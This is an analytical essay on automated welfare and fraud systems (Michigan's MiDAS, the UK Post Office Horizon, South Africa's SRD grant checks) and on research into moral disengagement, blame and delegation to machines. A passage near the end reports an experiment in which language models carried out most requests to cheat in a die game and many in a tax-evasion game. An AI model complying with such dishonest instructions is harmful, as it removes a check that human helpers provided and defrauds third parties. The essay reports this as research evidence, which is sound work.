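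In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received that amount, or more if their losses were greater. A flat payment is quick to make because officials don't have to calculate what each family lost. The €30,000 is generous to someone who repaid €2,000, but it covers less than a third of a demand like Leysner's, without counting a lost home or years of illness. Amnesty also criticised the scheme for offering no separate redress for discrimination.

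Larger compensation claims need an individual assessment, and by 2021 poor cooperation between authorities and a complicated procedure were already causing delays. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and officials have since accepted more than half of them as victims. It is unclear how many of those families had been fully compensated by 2026.

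## Why does the affected person have to prove the output wrong?

Robodebt made people disprove debts that no official had established, and Dutch fraud teams stopped parents' payments before looking at their individual cases. An agency can make people disprove its software's output without claiming that the software is infallible. Michigan's unemployment agency treated unanswered questions as evidence of fraud. English courts assumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. South Africa's social security agency let people appeal but not submit new evidence.

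### Unanswered questionnaires in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to handle as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), opened to claimants in October 2013. When it flagged a claim for possible fraud, the claimant got a questionnaire. Choosing certain multiple-choice answers or failing to return the form led to a finding of fraud, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw.

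Fraud means deliberate deception, and an unreturned form is poor evidence of intent. Suppose 7 percent of flagged claimants had committed fraud, and half of the guilty and half of the innocent didn't reply. Innocent people would then make up 93 percent of those who didn't reply, the same share as among everyone flagged. The agency would find everyone who didn't reply guilty, even if the software worked as designed.

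Some of the questions would also have been hard to answer, because MiDAS searched for fraud in claims going back six years before its launch. A state lawyer disclosed this at a hearing described in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

An accused person had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, the state could take wages and tax refunds worth up to four times the alleged fraud. But the state's Auditor General found that many people never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016). Those who did might not have understood it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency suspected them of fraud.

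MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Auditor General had found that only 8 percent of fraud findings survived an appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could have been misleading, but the state's review produced almost the same result. Neither figure shows how many claimants had received the right amount of benefit, since a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

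Claimants then spent years establishing that they could sue. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited their class action to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), so someone whose wages the state had started taking in 2014 was too late. The agency also argued that the claimants had other remedies and did not need damages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2021). That argument is less persuasive because the agency had not told people clearly what it was accusing them of.

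The court rejected the argument by four votes to three in July 2022 and allowed claims for damages. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, but it covered only about 3,000 of them, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Ferguson's *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (2023) reported that, in a separate federal case, a divided appeals court sharply criticised the state's use of the system but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury.

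### The presumption that computers work

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It could also prosecute them itself for theft or false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

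Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and the courts fell back on a common law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption as being that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant can rebut this by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the side relying on the evidence then has to prove that the software worked.

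The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so in principle a subpostmaster had only to raise a doubt about Horizon. To do that convincingly, the subpostmaster needed to know what kind of fault could have affected that branch on those dates, but at the counter they could see only that the money didn't match the figure on the screen. The useful evidence included detailed transaction records, Fujitsu's log of known errors, and records of when its staff had altered branch accounts remotely.

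Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly sought more information about Horizon's faults, but the trial went ahead, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Other subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often because they had signed off figures they couldn't explain and hoped to avoid prison.

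The Post Office could point out that Horizon worked in thousands of branches every day, but this was weak evidence about the branches it prosecuted. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts. In a network of 12,000 branches, the software would produce about 216 false shortfalls over 15 years while being right 99.99 percent of the time. Investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, so these errors would be concentrated in the branches they investigate.

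In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that there was no loss. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, apart from some that the Court of Appeal had already considered.

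The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Solicitors Journal says the volume highlights the human effects of the misuse of computer evidence. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate.

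It is hard to blame the presumption alone, because the Post Office also often failed in its legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. Many subpostmasters could have rebutted the presumption with proper disclosure. Even under the old rule, section 69, a prosecutor might have satisfied the court without that disclosure by calling a witness who sincerely believed that the system worked. The experience with Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software, suggests as much. Branches used it in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, and its critics say that it too led to wrongful convictions. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that the Post Office was still objecting to appeals in Capture cases in June 2026.

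The presumption reduced the consequences of the Post Office's failures for the Post Office itself, because its evidence stood as long as it kept quiet about faults. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. It also worried that requiring proof for every device would slow down trials, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had campaigned on the issue for years, told Computer Weekly that he wanted a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The presumption appears to have remained in force in late 2026.

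### An appeal that repeats the check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to roughly 8 million people aged 18 to 59. Anyone with more than R624 a month in income or financial support is ineligible. People have to apply online.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant against government databases of taxpayers, students on state aid and people with unemployment insurance. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money came into their account that month. If the total exceeds R624, the automated process refuses the grant, whatever the money was for. If the database and bank results conflict, SASSA uses the bank's.

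This test treats a deposit as income, although poor people often share accounts or hold money for others. For *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Those who had failed the bank check described 230 deposits, of which 51 were money held for somebody else and only 31 were pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes took payment through the respondent's account.

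A refused applicant could appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days. But the regulations, quoted in the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), barred appellants from submitting any evidence or information missing from the original application. The application had no place to upload evidence. According to Howson and colleagues, the appeal consisted of rerunning the same automated checks.

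An appeal of this kind can fix an error caused by an outdated database if somebody updates the database in the meantime. It can't do much when SASSA has misinterpreted a real deposit, because the deposit will still be in the bank's records for that month. Among survey respondents who had applied, 84 percent had appealed at least once, but only 5.3 percent had ever won. The survey evidence is limited because respondents reported their own incomes and the Institute for Economic Justice, where the researchers worked, was one of the organisations suing the government. The researchers also deliberately sampled people who had missed payments, so the results can't show how common errors were among all applicants.

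In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the online-only rule, the bank and database checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He accepted that a programme of this size needed safeguards against fraud. But both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and he found it absurd to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's records up to date. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular payments that a person has a legal right to receive. The government had conceded during the case that its appeal process was too narrow.

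The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given judgment three months later. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.

### What a low number of successful appeals can hide

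In each country, the agency or its contractor held most of the evidence, while the person accused or refused often had only the result. A one-line refusal such as "alternative income source identified" doesn't tell an applicant which deposit caused the problem. Michigan's notices did not make the accusation clear, so claimants could not easily answer it. Without reasons, people have to guess what evidence would help them, and the agency can then treat their failure to provide it as confirmation of the result.

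The people who most need a correction may be the least able to seek one. In the South African survey, people were less likely to appeal if they lacked reliable internet access, a university or college education, or their own phone to apply on. Some interviewees couldn't afford the fare to a SASSA office, and one had heard from others that "The appeal doesn't change anything."

Giving up can be reasonable. If an appeal has a chance *p* of success, the amount at stake is *L* and the cost of appealing is *c*, then it pays to appeal only when

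*pL* > *c*.

The Citizen reported that South African authorities approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1.1 percent. At that rate, an appeal over one month's grant of R370 is worth about R4 on average, well below a bus fare or the value of an hour spent in a queue. People with good cases can improve their odds, but only if they know their cases are good.

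Agencies can mistake the resulting silence for accuracy. Suppose three agencies each make 10,000 decisions against people, and nobody appeals against a correct decision.

| Agency | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Successful appeals | Decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reasons and a fair hearing | 200 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| Confusing letters and short deadlines | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 99% |
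| Appeals that repeat the first check | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 99% |

All three agencies could truthfully announce that 99 percent of their decisions stood, although one made 25 times as many mistakes as another. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* is the share of those that people appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, then

share of decisions overturned = *e* × *a* × *s*.

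An agency that knows only the result can't work out *e*. It can also lower the number of overturned decisions by making appeals harder, without making any decision more accurate.

Many people appeal in South Africa, but the success rate of their appeals is misleading. John Mokoele, the official in charge of social assistance appeals, told The Citizen that "enhanced and comprehensive data validation" had excluded many applicants. He added that most appellants now realised an appeal might not help them, because his department was conducting appropriate checks. Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the organisations suing the government, drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Brickhill told the court that there were a million appeals a month and that 99 percent failed, which "ought to be a massive red flag".

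The success rate can't settle the argument, because many unsuccessful appellants may really have too much income. But Brickhill is right that appeals which repeat the first check are poor evidence that the check is accurate. Brickhill also said that the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants, which is close to a 2021 estimate of 35 percent. The 2021 estimate was based on the assumption that the unemployment data was one to two years out of date, so it may not describe the system today.

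An agency could estimate its error rate much more cheaply by checking a sample of refusals than by waiting for appeals. If staff examined 400 refusals chosen at random, using the applicants' own evidence, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Michigan's review shows how much such a check can reveal, although it came after the state's agency had accused tens of thousands of people.

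### Scale, fraud and the cost of checking

The agencies had serious reasons for using automated checks. About 15 million people are on the South African grant's system. If staff spent ten minutes on each of them every month, they would need 2.5 million hours a month, which is the work of more than 15,000 full-time employees. Herman van Eeden, the lawyer for SASSA and the social development department, told the appeal judges that replacing automated decisions with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

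But an agency can let people correct mistakes without examining every case by hand. Spending ten minutes on each of a million monthly appeals would take about 1,000 full-time staff. That is still a large number for a grant of R370 a month, and difficult cases would take longer, but it is a fifteenth of the first figure. Giving clear reasons might also reduce the number of hopeless appeals. Brickhill argued that the court's order would add an in-person option for the minority who can't apply online, without requiring SASSA to abandon its online system.

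Fraud is also real, and an agency that has to prove every suspicion before withholding a payment may lose money it can never recover. A December 2023 audit led Michigan lawmakers to demand an explanation for billions of dollars in fraudulent unemployment payments over two years, according to WHMI's *MI Lawmakers Investigate Billions in Fraudulent Unemployment Payouts*. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that the state's unemployment agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between 2020 and late 2022 and closed almost three-quarters of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS. In nearly 80 percent of the investigations still open in December 2022, the agency had not made payments. Withholding that money may have stopped many thieves, but it also left any honest claimants under investigation waiting to be paid.

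That argument is stronger for a short delay than for a final finding of guilt. An agency can hold back a suspicious payment while it investigates without declaring the claimant a fraudster and demanding four times the money. The same agency closed nearly all of 300,000 other fraud referrals after a manual review, so it could do at least some of its checking by hand.

Manual decisions can also be wrong. Dutch officials, for example, gave girls smaller student grants. People have always had to appeal against manual decisions, but after an automated refusal, there may be no official who knows enough about the case to correct a mistake.

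The largest cost in the South African dispute is for payments to more people, rather than staff. The Treasury argued that excluding irregular gifts and loans from the definition of income would cost up to R60 billion a year, enough to pay R370 a month to another 13.5 million people. Twala considered the government's cost estimates speculative and concluded that the government was using the bank checks to limit the number of recipients. The government denied this, saying the checks identified people who did not qualify.

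A test that counts borrowed money as income saves the government money by refusing people who may have none of their own, whether or not the government intended this. Brickhill told the appeal judges that if the government needed to limit the number of recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly. A refused applicant could then argue about who deserves help, instead of having to account for a sister's deposit in a system that provides no way to explain it.

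## Does technical description make harm seem ordinary?

When South Africa's social security agency refuses a grant with the words "alternative income source identified", the refusal sounds like a finding of fact, even if the income was a deposit from the applicant's sister. Critics of bureaucracy have long argued that language like this affects the officials who use it as well as the people who receive it. An official who records a data match may never think of it as leaving somebody without money for food.

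The best-known versions of this argument come from books about genocide and apartheid, based on trials, archives and theory rather than experiments. Psychologists have since tested parts of the argument, with mixed results.

### Arendt and Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the trains that took Jews from across Europe to ghettos and extermination camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended his trial in Jerusalem in 1961. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a man who spoke in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She thought "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity, had predisposed him to become a great criminal, and she called this the banality of evil.

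Nazi officials followed rules about language, writing "evacuation" or "special treatment" when they meant deportation or killing. Arendt thought these terms kept officials from connecting their work with what they had always understood as murder, even though they knew what they were doing. Her claim could also apply in a welfare office, where a caseworker who enters a refusal code knows that the applicant will get nothing.

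Arendt supported Eichmann's death sentence and rejected the defence that he had been a cog in a machine, because a court tries a person and not a system.

In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth challenged Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. She used the papers and recorded conversations he left in Argentina, where he had hidden after the war. Arendt had seen only a fraction of this material. Talking with Nazi sympathisers in 1957, Eichmann boasted about his work and said he regretted not killing more Jews. Stangneth concludes that he was a committed ideologue who played the dull official in court to save his life.

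This is strong evidence against Arendt's account of Eichmann, but it doesn't show that every clerk who handled the timetables shared his beliefs. The historian Christopher Browning thinks the banality of evil describes many perpetrators well, though not Eichmann. Stangneth's work is also a reason to be careful with officials who say they only did the paperwork. In Australia, the Royal Commission found deliberate deception behind assurances about Robodebt that had sounded like routine administration.

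### Technical duty and impartial office

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that the genocide depended on ordinary features of modern organisations. Each person does a small part of the work and may never see the result. Superiors judge people on how well they do their part, so technical responsibility for doing the job properly replaces moral responsibility for its effects. Organisations also describe people in terms with no moral content. In Bauman's example, a railway manager thinks in tonnes per kilometre, whether the train carries people, sheep or barbed wire. Bauman considered bureaucracy necessary for the Holocaust but not enough to cause it.

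Paul du Gay, another sociologist, replied in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) that Bauman had overlooked the morality of holding an office. Following Max Weber, du Gay argues that officials need moral discipline to set aside their private loyalties and enthusiasms, and that doing so protects the public. An official who pays a benefit to a claimant she dislikes is not morally numb. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller student grants were acting on their own ideas about what girls needed, and a stricter sense of impersonal duty might have stopped them. The Nazis themselves had little respect for impartial office, and a law of April 1933 removed most Jewish officials and many political opponents from the civil service.

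Du Gay's defence works well when officials break the rules of their office, as the Robodebt officials did when they violated the standards he praises by misleading Cabinet and the Ombudsman. It is less helpful when an official correctly applies a harsh rule, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule. Bauman's description fits that official better, although a troubled conscience would not have given the official power to change the rule.

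### Administrative evil, apartheid and AI

Guy Adams and Danny Balfour applied similar ideas to public administration in *Unmasking Administrative Evil* (1998). They argue that people doing their normal jobs can contribute to terrible harm without realising they are doing anything wrong. They call it moral inversion when an institution persuades its staff that a harmful project is good. One of their cases is the American rocket programme's use of Wernher von Braun and his team, whose wartime missiles were built by slave labourers.

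This theory is hard to disprove, because officials who admit wrongdoing confirm that evil took place, and a sincere denial can be taken as proof that the evil was hidden from them. The theory needs a sign of hidden wrongdoing other than a critic's disapproval of the outcome. In 2000, the political scientist Melvin Dubnick questioned whether Adams and Balfour had made a rigorous case for the concept.

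In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied South Africa's system of racial classification. The Population Registration Act of 1950 assigned everyone a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials judged people by their appearance and by how others in the community regarded them. Some reportedly put a pencil in a person's hair to see whether it would stay. Boards heard appeals and moved some people from one race to another, which could put members of the same family in different categories. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way such a category can twist a person's life.

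Bowker and Star show convincingly that apartheid depended on racial classification paperwork, because the state could not have enforced its race laws without deciding who belonged to which race. The case is weaker evidence that the paperwork made apartheid seem neutral. The government openly pursued racial separation, and the people it classified could see that the system was political. Categories can also expose harm, and Bowker and Star accept that nobody can do without them. Researchers could not have measured the racial gap in Allegheny County's child-welfare investigations if the county had not recorded race.

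Dan McQuillan applies Arendt's argument to AI in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that machine learning spreads thoughtlessness through institutions because people act on results they cannot question and the system optimises a measure with no means of doubting it. He fears this suits authoritarian politics, especially when governments are cutting public services.

Some officials share part of McQuillan's worry. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, participants described public servants who relied on AI outputs without reflecting much on them. But one participant also described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it was completely different from the original. Caseworkers in Colorado also kept thinking for themselves when they disputed their risk scores, as did Polish clerks who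 quietly worked around their formula. McQuillan's argument is more persuasive about institutions where staff have doubts but no power to act on them.

### Where comparisons with atrocity mislead

The purpose of the Nazi deportations was to kill people, while a welfare office exists mainly to pay people. The office may rightly refuse someone who doesn't qualify, and with a limited budget it must refuse somebody. Unlike a critic of genocide, a critic of a welfare office therefore has to show that particular refusals were wrong or that the rule behind them was unfair.

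Claimants also keep legal and political rights that the victims of genocide and apartheid had lost. They can go to court, talk to journalists and vote. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, people used some of these rights to win settlements or compensation, although it took years.

The comparison with Eichmann can also lead investigators to look for unthinking functionaries and miss a senior official who understood the problem and hid it. A benefits manager whom critics compare with Eichmann will reasonably reject the comparison, and may then ignore an accurate criticism of the letters the office sends.

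Some of the same psychology could still operate in both settings. To find out, researchers would need to study people who do small or moderate harm, because the behaviour of perpetrators of genocide can't show how a benefits clerk will respond to a form.

### Four mechanisms that researchers can test

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts they would normally think wrong. He identified eight, and four of them together cover most of what critics mean when they say that technical language and procedures make harm seem ordinary.

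| Mechanism | Example in a benefits office | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemistic labels | Managers call a cut an "adjustment" | People judge an act less harshly under a milder name |
| Displaced responsibility | A clerk says that the computer refused the claim | People feel or receive less blame when they follow a system |
| Diffused responsibility | The designer, manager and clerk each do one part | People do more harm when they share the work |
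| Distance from victims | The clerk sees a file and never meets the claimant | People do more harm when they can't see who suffers |

Walker and colleagues tested the effect of euphemisms directly in a 2021 study, in which 1,906 Americans judged various acts described in different words. People judged an act more favourably when it was called "enhanced interrogation", for example, instead of "torture". The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when participants also read a detailed account of what had happened. This suggests that mild labels most influence people who know little else about a case. In a benefits system, they might therefore affect a minister reading a summary more than a clerk talking to the applicant.

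The classic evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s. He told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When they could hear the man through a wall, 25 of 40 continued to the highest level. When he sat in the same room, 16 did, and when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 12 did. In another version, someone else gave the shocks while the participant only helped with the test, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This is evidence for diffused responsibility, though these participants' task was also less unpleasant.

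Researchers who later examined Milgram's records found that participants were more likely to continue if they doubted that the shocks were real. His figures may therefore exaggerate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. They are also a poor guide to how many clerks would refuse to send an unfair letter, since a clerk could lose their job for refusing, while Milgram's participants could walk out.

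Computers offer a new way to displace responsibility. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of the computer as a scapegoat. Blaming a computer can seem plausible when it has taken over a task from someone in a responsible position, but a machine cannot bear moral blame. If many people contributed to a harm, its victims may blame the system because they don't know whom else to blame. The people responsible may encourage this deliberately or just benefit from it.

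*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, describes how public algorithms often shift responsibility among front-line staff, software and managers. Engineers who regard possible harm as the concern of someone else in the chain make it even harder to tell who is responsible.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, connected these ideas with automation bias in articles published in 2004 and 2006. She argued that software can become a "moral buffer" that lets users feel less accountable for a decision because the harm is remote and the computer seems to have authority. She wrote about missile controls and a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment is futile. On this account, automation bias leads people to accept a wrong answer, and the buffer removes the unease that might have made them check it.

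Cummings argued from interface design and earlier psychology research, and did not measure how responsible users felt. Some emotional distance can also be useful. A caseworker who has to refuse twenty people in a day may treat the last one more fairly if the earlier refusals were not devastating to the caseworker.

### Outrage at a discriminating algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people react less strongly when a machine discriminates. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and the others read that an algorithm had.

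In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. The first 240 participants had shown no significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample after registering the change. Five further studies, including one with a quasi-representative British sample, found gaps in the same direction. The effect therefore seems real, but the algorithm's discrimination still provoked a good deal of outrage.

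The results are less clear for the organisation that uses the algorithm. In another study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| After learning of it | 65 | 60 |

The discrimination raised outrage by about 41 points in the algorithm group and 49 in the human group. But the algorithm group had started out angrier because an algorithm was used, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. For a government agency that hopes to avoid public pressure, the final level of anger probably matters more than the increase. When participants in a different study judged two discriminating companies side by side, they were slightly less negative about the one that used an algorithm (54 versus 60).

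*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) suggests that people may be angry at first because they resent the use of a machine with no understanding of fairness to make a decision that seems to need a human being. An agency that automates refusals could therefore provoke anger before anyone finds a mistake.

Bigman and colleagues also found that people reacted differently to an algorithm depending on what they knew about the people behind it. When participants read that programmers at a sexist company had built the software, their outrage was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human who discriminated. Outrage was 5.52 without information about the programmers and 4.96 when the programmers worked for an egalitarian company. Technical framing could therefore lower outrage by leaving out the people who made the choices. Polish citizens might have reacted differently to their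 "employment potential" if they had known that officials were aiming for a 20–60–20 split.

Knowing about AI did not seem to narrow the gap between outrage at a human and outrage at an algorithm. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, the gap was largest for those who said they knew the most about AI.

In the last of the eight studies, 225 men judged whether the company was legally liable for intentional discrimination. Their average rating was 67 out of 100 when a human had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. The lower rating for the algorithm may be reasonable, since the question was about intent, and a company can use a biased tool without wanting to exclude women.

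People may also shift their blame from the machine to the humans around it. In the experiments in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants did not blame an AI more when it gave a discriminatory reason, but they did blame its developer and user more. Failing to condemn the machine might help to normalise stereotypes, according to the study. Bigman and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked participants whether men are statistically better at mathematics than women. Agreement averaged about 20 out of 100 after either kind of discrimination.

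Nearly all of these participants were onlookers judging invented companies. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human. The difference among women was in the same direction but smaller, and just short of statistical significance. A person who has lost a benefit may react more strongly than either group, whether a human or an algorithm made the decision.

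### Cheating through a machine

The outrage experiments concern how people judge harm, while Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether delegation makes people more willing to do wrong themselves. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a machine to do it.

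| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report, say, a six when the die showed a two. Those with the dial could turn it towards profit and let the machine choose which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people can avoid stating what they want. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

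The percentages are not perfectly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people choosing among three sets of training examples. The main findings also held for the size of the reported rolls, but some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise rather than cheating.

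Political targets can resemble the dial in the experiment. The Dutch finance ministry set a savings target for the benefits office without naming any parent who should lose money. A minister who would never order staff to accuse an innocent family might still set a target that encourages them to do so. The experiment makes this plausible, but its participants were taking a few cents from researchers and, unlike a minister, did not have to answer to voters and courts.

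When people gave instructions in ordinary language, it mattered much less whether they were addressing a machine. In the die game, the researchers found no evidence that participants requested more cheating from language models than from human helpers. In a later experiment, where participants could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and humans to declare 85 percent. The chance to be vague therefore seems to have mattered much more than the use of a machine.

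The difference was greater among those who received the instructions. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. But the comparison suggests that an agency could lose a safeguard through automation, because employees may object to what they are asked to do. Colleen Taylor emailed the head of the department to complain about Robodebt because she had to work with it, and a program that divides income by 26 cannot make such a complaint.

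Köbis and colleagues say their results are consistent with theories of moral disengagement. They also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that vague delegation increases cheating, but weaker evidence about the psychology behind it.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps choosing an agent in advance kept people from changing their minds for selfish reasons. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people behaved about as generously whether a partner had chosen to let a language model decide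 or the decision had gone to the model at random.

### Does following an algorithm reduce blame?

Officials have a stronger reason to hide behind software if doing so reduces the blame they receive. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether it does, using real money. Participants solved logic puzzles, then decided whether another player's payment should depend on that player's own performance or a substitute's. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm that performed as well as the participants did. The affected player could then reward or punish the person who made the choice.

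When the substitute did badly, players punished people less for relying on the algorithm than for relying on a person. The type of substitute made no difference when it did well. But participants were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm, so they did not seem to foresee that it could reduce their punishment.

Ozer and colleagues found no such protection for a public official. They asked representative samples of Americans about a judge who gave probation instead of prison to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm recommended probation and the judge agreed, and in others it recommended prison and the judge disagreed.

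The first study pooled two surveys with about 2,800 respondents. They blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than a judge who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. They also blamed a judge who rejected the advice slightly more, by 6 percent of the scale. In a second study with 1,423 respondents, neither difference was significant. Respondents in the first study reacted much the same way when the advice came from a probation officer instead.

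Some people blamed the judge who followed the algorithm for not relying more on personal judgment. But when the judge rejected the advice, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 percent more blame than those with the least.

The two experiments' results may differ because Feier's participants delegated the whole task, while Ozer's judge kept the final decision. A caseworker who approves a refusal after seeing a score resembles the judge. A minister who lets software issue refusals is more like Feier's participants and might escape more of the blame. Neither study tested that comparison directly, and they also differ in whether the person assigning blame had lost anything.

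Officials may also care less about public opinion than about blame from their supervisors. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to make a lenient decision in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. They may have overestimated this protection, or they may have found the recommendation informative.

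### "Not an essential need"

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development offers Special Needs Grants to people who can't afford urgent costs, including food. In September 2026, 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* reported that the ministry had refused food grants more than 8,000 times over six years under the code "not an essential need". The article cited documents that 1News had obtained under the Official Information Act.

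One applicant had publicised such a refusal five years earlier. According to Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021), a woman in Lower Hutt asked for NZ$20 for food after paying a vet. An operator refused by telephone, telling her that she had spent her last two grants on vet bills. She then received a letter saying that she did not qualify because food was "Not an essential need". She told Newshub that the letter had shocked her, though the refusal had not angered her. The ministry said that somebody had chosen the wrong item from a drop-down menu and that the computer had apparently generated the letter from it. It added that staff should never classify food as "not essential".

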